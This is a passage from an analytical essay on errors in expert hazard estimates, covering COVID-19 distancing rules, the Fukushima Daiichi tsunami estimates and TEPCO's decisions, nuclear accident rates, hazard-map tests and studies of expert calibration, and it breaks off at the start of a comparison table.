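McAndrew and Reich also tried to avoid the problem that makes the Ebola projection hard to score. They asked experts for two forecasts of cases in Texas, one if the state loosened its restrictions and one if it did not, so that the experts could not blame a bad forecast on a change of policy. The state reopened shops, and the forecast that assumed looser restrictions was off by 23%, compared with 54% for the other.

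### The rule of one to two metres

During the pandemic, governments also told people how far apart to stand. WHO recommended 1 metre, Australia 1.5, and the United States, Canada and Britain 2. These were estimates of how far the hazard reached, based on the belief that people catch respiratory diseases mainly from large droplets, which fall to the ground within 1 to 2 metres.

*How did we get here* (Randall, Ewing and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to the German scientist Carl Flügge, whose team measured how far bacteria travelled from people's mouths in the 1890s. The team found bacteria about 2 metres from people speaking, 4 metres from people coughing and 9 metres from people sneezing. Another researcher, who allowed for ordinary indoor air currents, found them at 12.5 metres, and in a later experiment in the House of Commons they travelled more than 21 metres. Flügge's group did mention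 a distance of about 1 metre, but only for tuberculosis and for a particular length of exposure.

Later health officials kept using the short distance but forgot the conditions attached to it. In 1910 Charles Chapin, an influential American health officer, argued that diseases spread by close contact and that worrying about the air would distract people from preventing such contact. Photographs taken in the 1940s captured the spray from coughs and sneezes but covered only 1 to 2 metres, which kept attention on that distance.

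Health agencies also came to assume that only particles smaller than 5 micrometres stay in the air. In the 1930s, William Wells had put the limit at about 100 micrometres. Randall and colleagues think officials took the smaller figure from research on which particles reach deep into the lungs, and confused those with the particles that stay in the air. A 5-micrometre particle falls about 400 times more slowly than a 100-micrometre one. It takes about half an hour to fall 1.5 metres in still air, which is long enough to drift across a room.

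The rule lasted partly because people who stand close to a patient are more likely to be infected, which officials took as evidence that droplets spread the disease. But airborne spread would produce the same pattern, because exhaled air is most concentrated near the person breathing it out.

Finding bacteria at 9 metres doesn't show that anyone would catch a disease there, so it doesn't establish that the 2-metre rule was too short by a factor of 4.5. The rule's main fault was a model error about how the virus spreads. Virus can build up in a badly ventilated room until people on the far side are at risk, and moving everyone another metre apart does little about that. Ventilation and good masks help more. Keeping apart still reduced the risk, even though officials were wrong about why.

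Evidence of airborne spread appeared early in 2020. Infections among hospital staff in Wuhan fell sharply after hospitals introduced full precautions against it. Researchers also found the virus's genetic material on air vents in patients' rooms, although this does not prove the virus there was still infectious. Studies had already shown that the warm, moist cloud of exhaled breath carries droplets of all sizes much further than the rule assumed.

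WHO was slow to accept that COVID-19 is airborne. *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game* recounts that WHO's director-general called the virus airborne on 11 February 2020 and withdrew the word at the same press conference. On 28 March WHO announced that "COVID-19 is NOT airborne". According to Jimenez, Marr and colleagues (2022), in *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission*, WHO acknowledged 13 months later, on 30 April 2021, that transmission through aerosols was important. The CDC did so a week later.

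Jimenez and colleagues argue that the delay led people to spend too much on disinfecting surfaces and putting up plastic screens, and too little on ventilation and masks. Several of them had argued for airborne spread during the dispute, so their explanation of WHO's motives deserves more caution than the dates they give. Even so, Randall and colleagues note that WHO's infection-control committee had several experts on handwashing and none on airborne transmission, which probably made the error harder for it to notice.

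### Lead time and combined forecasts

Forecasting hubs now routinely collect epidemic forecasts from many teams in a standard form, combine them and score them against the outcome. These forecasts mostly cover the next few weeks, and *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* reports general agreement that accuracy falls rapidly beyond a month.

Compound growth is one reason. If forecasters think cases double every $d$ days and the true doubling time is $D$, then after $t$ days their forecast is too high by a factor of

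$$2^{\,t\left(\frac{1}{d} - \frac{1}{D}\right)}$$

With $d = 20$ and $D = 25$, the factor is only 1.1 after two weeks but 2.8 after 150 days. An error of that size in the growth rate is therefore hard to notice in a short test like the one the CDC ran in September 2014. But it would not have made the projection 28 times too high. For that, growth had to slow dramatically or stop. People change their behaviour during an epidemic, and longer forecasts leave more time for this to happen.

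Combining forecasts usually helps. McAndrew and Reich's combined forecast ranked in the top half of the individual experts on 36 of 44 questions, and pooling several models' projections gave more reliable ranges in the American COVID-19 scenario project. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* describes earlier comparisons in which people tended to beat models at predicting cases, while combined models beat people at predicting COVID-19 deaths. But averaging forecasts will not remove a mistake that every forecaster makes, as with undetected infections in March 2020.

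The CDC's influenza hub combines forecasts from about 30 teams for the current week and the next three. In *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026) scored the hub's forecasts over three winters with a measure that penalises wide ranges and misses. The simple median of the teams' forecasts of national hospital admissions scored between 26% and 44% better than a baseline built from the previous week's figure.

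Frutos and colleagues also tried giving more weight to teams that had recently done well. For national admissions, at least one version of this weighting beat the simple median in each of the three winters, but no single version beat it in all three, and two versions scored more than three times worse than the median in the first winter. They suggest keeping the simple median for now, since nobody knows in advance which weighting will work.

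The simple median's 95% ranges for national admissions contained the outcome 81% of the time in 2022–23, when influenza arrived unusually early, and about 91% of the time in the next two winters. *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* found that 90% ranges for the next 14 days often contained close to 90% of outcomes, but the influenza ranges also contained fewer outcomes in mid-November, when admissions rose earlier than forecasters had expected.

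## Tsunami height and accident frequency at Fukushima Daiichi

When Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) got permission in 1966 to build the first reactor at Fukushima Daiichi, on Japan's Pacific coast, it assumed that no tsunami there would rise above 3.1 metres. On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake caused a far larger one that flooded the site. The water cut power to the cooling systems, and three of the six reactors melted down. About 150,000 people had to leave their homes, according to the Japanese parliament's inquiry, NAIIC.

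TEPCO estimates that the tsunami was about 13 metres high near its tide gauge and found signs that the water had reached 16 to 17 metres in parts of the site's southwest. The Los Angeles Times article *Japan underestimated tsunami threat at Fukushima, U.N. experts say* (2011) gives about 15 metres. Engineers at the plant measured heights from a local reference level about 0.7 metres below mean sea level.

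### How the estimate changed

The first estimate, 3.1 metres, was the water level measured in 1960 at a port 50 km south of the future plant. The tsunami had crossed the Pacific from Chile after the largest earthquake ever recorded, of magnitude 9.5. *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, a study by the UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA, reports that 3.1 metres was still the official design height in 2011, although TEPCO had recalculated the hazard several times. The table compares TEPCO's main results with the 13 metres that the tsunami reached in 2011.

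| Year | Basis | Height at the shore | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Tide record from the Chilean tsunami | 3.1 m | 4.2 too low |
| 2002 | Magnitude 8 earthquake, from a standard list | 5.7 m | 2.3 too low |
| 2008 (trial) | Magnitude 8.3 earthquake in the ocean trench off Fukushima | 8.4–10.2 m | 1.3–1.5 too low |
| 2008–09 (trial) | Repeat of an earthquake in the year 869 | 8.7–9.2 m | 1.4–1.5 too low |
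| 2009 | As in 2002, with new seabed and tide data | 6.1 m | 2.1 too low |

The first trial calculation is better known for a larger number, 15.7 metres, its estimate of how high the water would climb on the southern part of the site. The comparable measurement is the 16 to 17 metres that the water reached on land, so the calculation was too low by a factor of less than 1.1.

TEPCO's engineers came so close partly by luck. They had assumed an earthquake of magnitude 8.3, and the magnitude 9 earthquake in 2011 released about 11 times as much energy. But they had made a cautious choice by modelling theirs on an 1896 earthquake that caused a 38-metre tsunami further north. In 2011, several sets of waves from different parts of the fault also reached Fukushima Daiichi almost together and reinforced one another, which nobody had considered possible. At TEPCO's other plant, 10 km away, the waves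 did not coincide and the tsunami was lower.

### The short record and the missing earthquake

TEPCO's earthquake records for the area went back to 1611, or about 400 years. The IAEA thinks planners should have allowed for events that happen roughly once in 10,000 years. A 400-year record has only about a 4% chance of containing such an event. In the 1960s it was common international practice to compensate for short records by assuming that an earthquake larger than any known in the region would strike as near the plant as possible, but Japanese utilities did not do this.

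The records showed no large earthquake in the part of the Japan Trench opposite Fukushima, where the Pacific plate slides under Japan, and planners took this as a reason not to expect one. They could have drawn a different conclusion from the earthquakes above magnitude 9 that struck Chile in 1960 and Alaska in 1964, on faults of the same kind.

In 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a standard method for estimating tsunamis, and TEPCO used it to run 145 simulations. Engineers varied the position, depth and angle of the faults, but the method's fixed list of places where earthquakes could start omitted the trench off Fukushima, so all 145 simulations shared the same model error. The rest of the method seems to have been sound, since it gave heights much closer to those of the 2011 tsunami once TEPCO put an earthquake in the trench.

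NAIIC found that electric power companies had been improperly involved in choosing the method, and that the regulator accepted it without checking whether it was valid. *Study says Fukushima disaster was preventable* (2015) describes a review by Synolakis and Kânoğlu that likewise blames poor hazard analysis and regulatory failures.

### Why TEPCO did not act on the 2008 figure

A government body for earthquake research warned in July 2002 that a large tsunami-generating earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench, including off Fukushima. *TEPCO and its governance* (Okuyama, 2026) reports from court records that TEPCO's tsunami specialists decided around December 2007 to adopt this view. When the calculation gave a tsunami height of 15.7 metres, they began to study plans for a breakwater and a seawall.

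On 31 July 2008 Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division, decided to ask the Society of Civil Engineers to study the question. TEPCO would keep its existing design height until the society answered. Makoto Takao, who led the tsunami group, later testified that he "lost heart". A senior manager told prosecutors that protecting the plant against a 15.7-metre tsunami had seemed unrealistic to him, and admitted there had been no particular scientific grounds for overruling the specialists.

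The delay also held up other measures. In 2009 the specialists proposed a team from several departments, because they knew about seawalls but little about reactors. One manager objected that TEPCO could hardly ask busy manufacturers to design protection against an unknown water level. The specialists could no longer set that level themselves, because Muto had handed the question to the Society.

TEPCO had reasons to doubt the figure. The IAEA lists several, including that no large earthquake had been recorded off Fukushima and that other utilities used the same standard method. A government disaster council had also decided in 2007 not to plan for such an earthquake. The trial calculation based on the earthquake of 869 predicted no flooding at the level of the main buildings, which stood on ground 10 metres high. TEPCO therefore had conflicting answers, and which one to believe was harder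 to see in 2008 than it is now.

These were reasons to keep studying the hazard, but TEPCO could have protected the plant in the meantime. NAIIC found that TEPCO and the regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the site could cut off all electricity. Some precautions were cheap. Another company, Japan Atomic Power, waterproofed the doors at its Tokai Daini plant between December 2008 and September 2009 for 33 million yen, a few hundred thousand dollars.

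Waterproofing might have worked better than a seawall. In the 2008 calculation, the water directly in front of Units 1 to 4 reached no more than 9.3 metres, which was lower than the ground there. If TEPCO had built a wall only where the calculation showed flooding, the wall might have left the seaward side of those reactors open.

Forecasting error explains only part of the gap between the 6.1-metre tsunami height TEPCO was using and the 13-metre tsunami that hit the plant. In 1966 its engineers did not know how large a tsunami could be. By 2008 they had a fairly accurate estimate, and managers chose not to use it. Better science would have reduced the engineers' uncertainty in 1966, but TEPCO also needed a rule about what to do while experts disagreed. Japan had no legal requirement to reassess the hazards at an existing plant, and according to the IAEA the regulator had no authority to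 change a plant's design height.

People who don't want to act on an estimate may also try to change it. On 3 March 2011, eight days before the disaster, TEPCO staff asked government officials to reword a draft statement that huge tsunamis had repeatedly struck this coast. The officials added that there was too little data to tell whether earthquakes like the one in 869 had recurred. TEPCO says it only wanted the text to be accurate.

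### The higher ground at Onagawa

The Onagawa plant, about 120 km up the coast from Fukushima Daiichi, was some 60 km nearer the epicentre and faced a tsunami of about the same height. Its reactors shut down safely. Its owner, Tohoku Electric, had also initially estimated a tsunami height of about 3 metres, but it built the plant at an elevation of 14.8 metres, almost five times as high.

Sasagawa and Hirata (2012), in *Tsunami evaluation and countermeasures at Onagawa Nuclear Power Plant*, describe how their company chose this height. Its engineers had compared several ground levels and preferred about 15 metres, but in 1968 they set up a committee of nine specialists in civil engineering, geophysics and other fields to advise them on tsunamis. The specialists warned that the tsunamis of 1896 and 1933 might not be the worst case, because an earthquake further south, like those of 869 and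 1611, could send higher waves to Onagawa. They concluded that about 15 metres would be enough.

Meshkati and Ryu (2014), in *Onagawa*, give much of the credit to Yanosuke Hirai, a vice president of Tohoku Electric from 1960 to 1975 who pressed for protection against natural disasters. He may be why the company took the question so seriously, but the committee's role in choosing the height is better documented.

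Tohoku Electric needed almost all of its margin. Its estimate of the tsunami height rose to 9.1 metres in 1987 and 13.6 metres in 2002. In 2011 the tide gauge recorded a tsunami of about 13 metres, and the earthquake lowered the ground by about 1 metre, leaving roughly 0.8 metres to spare. Some seawater still got into the basement of one reactor building through an intake channel. The company later began work on a seawall about 29 metres above sea level, according to JAIF, a Japanese nuclear industry association.

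Meshkati and Ryu attribute the different outcomes to the two companies' safety cultures. Geography probably mattered too. Onagawa lies on a coast of V-shaped inlets that amplify tsunamis, and people there had records of enormous waves. The coast at Fukushima is straight, and the tsunamis recorded there were only a few metres high.

TEPCO had also left a margin, putting its main buildings at more than three times the height of its first tsunami estimate. But the natural ground was 30 to 35 metres high, and TEPCO had dug away more than 20 metres of it, mainly to make cooling water cheaper to pump. It put the seawater pumps at 4 metres, less than a metre above the estimate. Onagawa's planners had no better forecast than TEPCO's, but they chose a height that was still sufficient when the forecast turned out to be badly wrong.

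### Why the shaking did less damage than the water

The earthquake also shook Fukushima Daiichi harder than its designers had expected. At Unit 2 the peak acceleration was 2.2 times the original design value, an error about as large as the one in the 2002 tsunami estimate. Yet the IAEA concluded that the shaking had no serious effect on the plant's safety. The buildings had strength in reserve because their designers had made them able to withstand more than three times the sideways force in ordinary building codes.

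The plant had no such reserve against flooding. If the water rose a metre above the design height, the plant would lose its ability to remove heat from the reactors, and if it rose a metre above the ground, it would flood the electrical equipment. Engineers call a point where a slightly larger hazard does far more damage a *cliff edge*. The margin before a cliff edge has to cover the likely error in the hazard estimate, because nothing beyond that point limits the harm.

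NAIIC thought the earthquake's shaking might have caused a small coolant leak in Unit 1. The IAEA later concluded that no leak had been large enough to affect the course of the accident.

### Calculated and observed accident rates

TEPCO also published estimates, in 2002 and 2004, of how often a severe accident would damage a reactor's containment, the structure that keeps radioactive material in. For each of Units 1 to 4, it put the frequency at 1.0 to 1.5 times per 100 million years. Containment was damaged at three of the four units in 2011, although TEPCO's figures implied a chance of only about 1 in 500,000 that this would happen at any of them in 40 years.

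These figures covered only accidents that begin inside the plant, such as a loss of cooling water. They left out earthquakes and tsunamis, which TEPCO estimated separately. In December 2004 it estimated that a tsunami would rise above the ground at Units 1 to 4 slightly less than once in 100,000 years. Okuyama writes that by the end of 2010 its engineers may have known of a figure only slightly below once in 10,000 years. Some of them took it for granted that such a tsunami would cut off the power needed to control the reactors. By these estimates, such a tsunami was hundreds or thousands of times as likely as all the accidents in the published figures combined.

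In 2008 TEPCO's specialists estimated that the sea would exceed the 5.7-metre design height about once in 1,000 years, a 4% chance over 40 years. NAIIC accuses TEPCO of using low probabilities to argue that protection was unnecessary, while also arguing that such calculations were too uncertain to base safety decisions on.

The worldwide record offers a broader test. Commercial reactors have run for more than 20,000 reactor-years in total, with three accidents that badly damaged a core: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi. That is about one accident per 6,700 reactor-years. A common safety target for existing reactors is less than one case of severe core damage per 10,000 reactor-years, and calculations for individual plants often give one in 100,000 or less. If accidents are independent and $\lambda$ is the number expected, the chance of at least three is

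$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda}\left(1 + \lambda + \frac{\lambda^2}{2}\right)$$

The chance is 32% at one accident per 10,000 reactor-years, where $\lambda$ is 2, and about 0.1% at one per 100,000, where $\lambda$ is 0.2. Three accidents are therefore compatible with the target but very hard to reconcile with the lower figure as an average for all reactors.

The estimated accident rate depends heavily on how one counts accidents, because there have been so few. Counting damaged reactors instead gives five, or one per 4,000 reactor-years, but the three at Fukushima failed for the same reason and are not independent evidence. Some people would leave out Chernobyl because it had an unusual design with no containment. Others would add two partial fuel meltdowns at Saint-Laurent in France, in 1969 and 1980. Each choice is defensible, but people make it already knowing which accidents happened.

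The estimated accident rate also depends on when the count stops. Reactors had accumulated about 14,500 reactor-years by March 2011, so a calculation made just after Fukushima gave one accident per 4,800 reactor-years. Even if everyone agreed on three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years, chance alone would leave a 95% range from about one per 2,300 to one per 32,000. The record also combines old and new reactors, so we can't infer from it how safe the newest ones are.

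### Tests of earthquake hazard maps

Japan's national earthquake maps had also underestimated the hazard off this coast. In 2012 the seismologists Seth Stein, Robert Geller and Mian Liu argued that such maps often fail, noting that Japan's showed less danger on the coast struck in 2011 than in several other regions. They blamed short records and wrong assumptions about how large an earthquake each fault could produce, and asked mapmakers to test their maps against what happens, as weather forecasters test their forecasts.

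Defenders of the maps, including Thomas Hanks, Gregory Beroza and Shinji Toda, replied that a probability map allows for rare, violent earthquakes, so one such earthquake cannot prove it wrong. A mapmaker can also use a sound method with bad information, such as too low a limit on an earthquake's size. This is a fair defence of the method, but if no single earthquake can count against a map, its makers need another way to test it.

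One way to test a hazard map is to compare it with the shaking at many places over a long period. In 2016 Edward Brooks, Stein and Bruce Spencer did this for Japan with a 510-year record. They compared the official maps with a uniform map, which showed the same hazard everywhere, and with maps that shuffled the official values at random. The uniform and shuffled maps better predicted the share of places where shaking would exceed the mapped level, but the official maps came closer to the strongest shaking at each place. The official maps seem to have had some success in telling more dangerous places from safer ones, but they were poorly calibrated. The test was also easier than a real forecast, because the mapmakers already knew much of this history.

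In 2020 Leah Salditch and colleagues compared California's hazard maps with 162 years of records and found that the maps generally predicted stronger shaking than people had experienced. Researchers had found the same in Italy. It is not clear how much of the difference comes from the maps and how much from the records, which may be incomplete or cover too few large earthquakes.

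## Error rates in large collections of expert estimates

Bravo and Fukushima are famous because estimates failed there, so they can't show how often experts are wrong. Some researchers have instead gathered hundreds or thousands of estimates from a field, good and bad, and compared them with later, more reliable values. Few of these estimates concern hazards, but the comparisons show how often the truth falls outside the range an expert gave.

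### Measurements in physics and medicine

Scientists usually report a measurement with a *standard uncertainty*, as in 100 ± 2. If they have judged the uncertainty correctly and their errors are normally distributed, the true value will differ from the reported one by more than two standard uncertainties about 5% of the time, and by more than five about once in 1.75 million measurements.

In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (2002, first published in 1986), Henrion and Fischhoff compared older measurements of quantities such as the speed of light with newer, more precise ones. They counted how often the new value fell outside the old measurement's 98% range, which should happen 2% of the time. According to the blog Overcoming Bias, it happened for 7% of 306 estimates of particle properties. In seven smaller sets of 14 to 40 estimates each, the share ranged from 7% to 57%, with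 a median of 14%.

In one well-known error, Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the electron's charge was off by three standard uncertainties because he used a wrong value for the viscosity of air. Yet this parameter error left his result only 0.6% from the true value. Studies of this kind therefore measure calibration and provide little information about error factors.

Agreement between experts is also weaker evidence than it looks. Henrion and Fischhoff describe a particle physics quantity for which six measurements before 1973 agreed reasonably well. Later, more accurate measurements differ from the average of those six by about seven standard uncertainties, and nothing in the experimental procedure explains why.

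*An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis* (Shlyakhter, 1994) extended this work to 340 pairs of measurements in nuclear and particle physics. Each pair had an early value and a recent one at least four times as precise. The recent value was more than two standard uncertainties from the early one in 15% to 30% of cases. It was more than four away in about 5%, roughly 700 times as often as the normal distribution predicts. These figures understate the full error rate because Shlyakhter discarded errors of ten or more standard uncertainties as probable blunders.

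He found a similar pattern in measurements of uranium in the soil around a former weapons plant at Fernald, Ohio. Laboratories had measured about 200 samples twice because lawyers wanted to know whether the first results would stand up in court.

In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) assembled a much larger collection, with 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities, and kept results that scientists had later retracted. For every pair of measurements of the same quantity, he divided the difference by their combined uncertainty.

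| Field | Differ by more than 2 uncertainties | Differ by more than 5 | Distance that covers 95% of differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 4.6% | 0.00006% | 1.96 |
| Medical trials | 18% | 2.0% | 3.5 |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% | 3.7 |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% | 4.0 |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% | 9.0 |

Results agreed least in the comparisons between laboratories, where several laboratories measured the same thing without knowing each other's results or what answer to expect. In the other fields, scientists who knew the expected answer may have kept looking for mistakes until they got close to it. Differences in quality between the laboratories could also explain part of the gap, but even national laboratories comparing basic physical standards differed by more than five times the uncertainty 6% of the time.

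Some causes of error are hard to imagine in advance. During the first five years of experiments at a large particle collider, nobody considered that local trains might affect measurements of a particle's mass. Current leaking from the railway flowed through the collider's vacuum pipe and disturbed its magnetic field. Repeating the measurement would not have removed this error, which is a model error, as in the example of the sunken lane below the water tank.

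### Population and energy projections

Forecasts of social trends were less reliable than physical measurements. In *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, also from 1994, Shlyakhter examined the United Nations' early-1970s projections of each country's population in 1985 and the US government's projections of energy use in 1990, both of which included low and high estimates. He assumed that the forecasters expected outcomes to fall within these ranges only 68% of the time, which is generous to them because such ranges are usually meant to cover most possibilities.

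The energy forecasts, made in 1983, 1985 and 1987, each covered about 180 sectors. In 144 of the 544 cases, or about a quarter, the error was more than 100 times the stated uncertainty, which suggests that some of the ranges were far too narrow. Shlyakhter excluded these cases. He also excluded 31 of the 164 countries in the population data because their errors were extreme, for example after unexpected migration. Even so, Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, report that the curve that best fits the remaining projections puts almost half of the outcomes more than two standard uncertainties from the projected values.

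The 1987 forecasts were somewhat more accurate than those from 1983, but their ranges were also narrower, so outcomes fell far outside them about as often. Similarly, physicists measuring the lifetime of free neutrons remained equally overconfident for decades because their stated uncertainties shrank along with their errors.

Shlyakhter proposed correcting for this by widening new ranges according to a field's past errors. If $x$ is an error measured in standard uncertainties, the chance of an error larger than $k$ is roughly

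$$P(|x| > k) \approx e^{-k/(0.7u + 0.6)}$$

for $k$ of 3 or more. The number $u$ describes how badly the field underestimates its uncertainty, and was about 1 for physical measurements and 3 for the projections. Setting the probability to 5% gives a $k$ of 3.9 for measurements and 8.1 for projections, compared with 1.96 for the normal distribution. So 95% ranges would have to be about twice as wide for measurements and four times as wide for projections. Bailey's figures for medicine and physics also support a doubling.

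When experts judge a quantity by ratios, the widening applies to its logarithm. If planners say a harm will reach 10 km, give or take a factor of 2, doubling the range changes this to a factor of 4 (2.5 to 40 km), and quadrupling it to a factor of 16.

How well this correction works depends on how closely the old estimates resemble the new one. Shlyakhter conceded that the available records are usually only partly relevant, and wanted analysts to state the correction separately so that others could remove it.

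### Ranges that people give from judgement

Most hazard estimates depend partly on judgement, and people's ranges are usually too narrow. Hammitt and Shlyakhter report that in typical studies of experts and lay people, between 20% and 45% of true values fell outside ranges meant to contain 98% of them. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgements by about 2,000 national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident, and especially prone to believing things that were false. They had strong incentives to be accurate, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. Friedman thinks these flaws can be corrected.

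In some fields experts do much better. Weather forecasters' probabilities of rain match how often it rains, and doctors are fairly well calibrated about whether patients will survive. Weather forecasters make many similar predictions and quickly learn the results, while an engineer who estimates the size of the largest tsunami in 10,000 years will probably never learn the answer.

### How Cooke scores a panel

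Roger Cooke, a specialist in risk analysis, developed a way to measure experts' calibration even when the answer to the main question is unknown. Analysts have used his method, the Classical Model, for nuclear safety, melting ice sheets, food-borne diseases and a long volcanic eruption on Montserrat. Each expert answers the main questions and about a dozen calibration questions from their own field. The analyst knows the answers to the calibration questions or will learn them soon. For each question, experts give a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile.

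These three numbers divide the possible answers into four regions. If an expert is well calibrated, 5% of the true answers will fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between it and the median, 45% between the median and the 95th percentile, and 5% above that. Let $p_i$ be these expected shares and $s_i$ the shares the expert actually achieves. The analyst measures the mismatch as

$$I = \sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

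which is zero for a perfect match. The expert's *statistical accuracy* is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. With $N$ questions, it is approximately the chance that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds $2NI$.

Suppose an expert answers ten questions. If the true answers fall into the four regions 1, 4, 4 and 1 times, the statistical accuracy is 0.83, the highest possible with ten questions. If they fall 2, 3, 3 and 2 times, it is 0.10. If they fall 0, 3, 3 and 4 times, four true answers are again outside the 90% ranges, but the statistical accuracy is only 0.008 because all four are above the ranges.

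To stop experts from scoring well just by widening their ranges, the analyst also scores *informativeness*, which is higher for narrower ranges. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, and can set the weight to zero for experts whose accuracy is too low. The panel's answer is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, analysed 49 panels since 2006, with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. About three-quarters of the experts had a statistical accuracy below 0.05. If they had all been well calibrated, about one in twenty would have scored that low. The test is lenient, because an expert whose 90% ranges miss the true value on four of ten questions can still score above 0.05. This happens, for example, when two true values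 fall below the expert's ranges, two fall above them, and the other six fall within them, three on each side of the expert's median.

These panels are good evidence about hazard experts because clients hired them for real decisions and nobody selected them because their estimates had turned out wrong. However, most of the calibration questions were about ordinary measurable quantities, such as how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. Experts who do badly on such questions could do better or worse when estimating a rare catastrophe.

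### Whether weighting experts by performance helps

In each study, Cooke and colleagues calculated performance weights from 80% of the calibration questions and scored the panel on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weighting gave a better combined score than equal weighting in 42 of the 49 studies.

The weighted panels' advantage came from narrower ranges. Their average statistical accuracy was 0.43, slightly worse than the 0.54 of panels with equal weights. A perfectly calibrated panel would average 0.5. Equal weights, which are simpler and give wider ranges, might therefore work just as well for choosing a safety margin.

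Asking experts for full distributions improved the best estimates more than weighting did. When analysts averaged the experts' medians, the typical error was 1.46 times as large as when they averaged the distributions with equal weights and took the median of the result, and 1.65 times as large as when they used performance weights. Cooke and colleagues describe the latter difference as a 65% improvement, but the error fell by 39% with performance weights, compared with 32% with equal weights.

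On the salmonella question, the true answer was 200. The average of 48 experts' medians was 533, too high by a factor of 2.7, because a few very high guesses pulled it up. The median of the combined distribution was close to 200.

Averaging the ends of experts' ranges is also a mistake. If one expert gives a 90% range of 0 to 1 and another gives 10 to 11, averaging the ends produces a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging their distributions, as McAndrew and Reich did for COVID-19, avoids this.

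Of the 569 weighted forecasts produced by the best method, 94 were within 10% of the true value and 28 were off by at least five times the true value. If a quantity can't be negative, an error that large means the forecast was at least six times the true value. The count of 28 therefore excludes large underestimates of such quantities, because a forecast that is too low can be off by at most 100%.

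In most panels, the differences in accuracy between experts do not seem to be due to luck alone. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers to each question among the members of a panel, 1,000 times per panel. If only luck separated the experts, the real panels should look like the shuffled ones. But in 20 of the 49 studies, the experts' average accuracy was higher than in 95% of the shuffled panels. Luck alone would produce two or three such studies.

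Identifying the best experts from a dozen questions is harder. In a study of ice sheets, eight of the 20 experts got some weight in at least one version of the test. For seven of them, the weight varied from zero to 100% depending on which questions were used to calculate it. Cooke writes in the magazine Resources that reputation is not a good substitute, because good forecasting is not correlated with citations or status.

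### The chance that a safety argument is flawed

Calibration questions cannot test an expert's estimate that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's formula for such cases, $(1-f)p + fq$, adjusts the reported chance $p$ for $f$, the chance that the argument behind it is flawed, and $q$, the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed.

To estimate $f$, Ord and colleagues separate three ways an argument can fail. The theory may be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin, not knowing about heat from radioactivity, calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. The model may leave something out, as the Bravo designers' model did. Or someone may make an arithmetic mistake. Hospital staff get the dose of a drug wrong in about 1% to 2% of cases, though lives depend on it, so Ord and colleagues think a one in 1,000 chance of error per simple calculation is not unreasonable.

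They apply this to a 1999 analysis of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York. Some people feared that it could create a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists put the chance at less than 2 in a billion per year of operation, with an argument of about 30 steps. Suppose each step has only a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error. Then

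$$f = 1 - (1 - 10^{-4})^{30} \approx 0.003$$

If $q$, the chance of disaster given a flaw, is one in 1,000, then the possibility of a flaw adds a risk of $fq$, or 3 in a million, which is 1,500 times the reported limit. It would add less than that limit only if $q$ were below about one in 1.5 million.

The argument did turn out to have a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth and other bodies having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but people can only observe this from a planet that survived. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when the accelerator had been running for five years. Their corrected argument gave a limit of one in a trillion per year, 2,000 times lower than the original, so a flaw in an argument doesn't necessarily mean that the danger is greater than people thought.

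The main objection to the formula is that nobody knows $q$. If analysts may pick any value they like, they could use the formula to condemn almost anything, because no one can prove that even dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do this, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster. This is a good reply, but it makes $q$ depend on what people know about possible mechanisms. Someone who understands the physics well could reasonably choose a very small $q$, and the formula can't show whether that choice is right.

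Error rates are still useful for spotting probabilities too low to be taken literally. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below $10^{-40}$ at a conference on global catastrophic risks. The chance of an unnoticed mistake in such an estimate is far larger than that.

Physicists can make a safety case more reliable by adding independent arguments. A 2008 analysis of whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous black hole gave three. The first is that black holes should evaporate at once. The second is that if they don't, they should keep an electric charge, so the Earth would have stopped similar ones arriving from space, and it has survived. The third is that if both claims are wrong, black holes that could quickly consume the Earth would already have destroyed certain stars that astronomers can still see.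 If each argument had a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed and the flaws were unrelated, the chance of all three failing together would be one in a billion. A shared mistake would make joint failure far more likely, as with the laboratory safeguards in Kansas.

Bailey's collection provides a check that doesn't require guessing $f$ or $q$. If errors followed a bell curve, differences of more than five times their uncertainty would occur about once in 1.75 million comparisons, but they occurred in 2% to 12% of comparisons in his four main fields. Ordinary mistakes and overlooked effects presumably caused most of them. A probability calculated from the far end of a bell curve can therefore be too low by a factor of tens of thousands, even in fields where scientists check one another's work.

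### The historical cases side by side

Plous reports in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* that NASA officially estimated the risk of losing a space shuttle at one in 100,000 launches. Challenger exploded on the shuttle programme's twenty-fifth mission. NASA flew 135 shuttle missions in all and lost two shuttles.

| Quantity | Case | Estimate | Outcome | Error factor | Kind of error |
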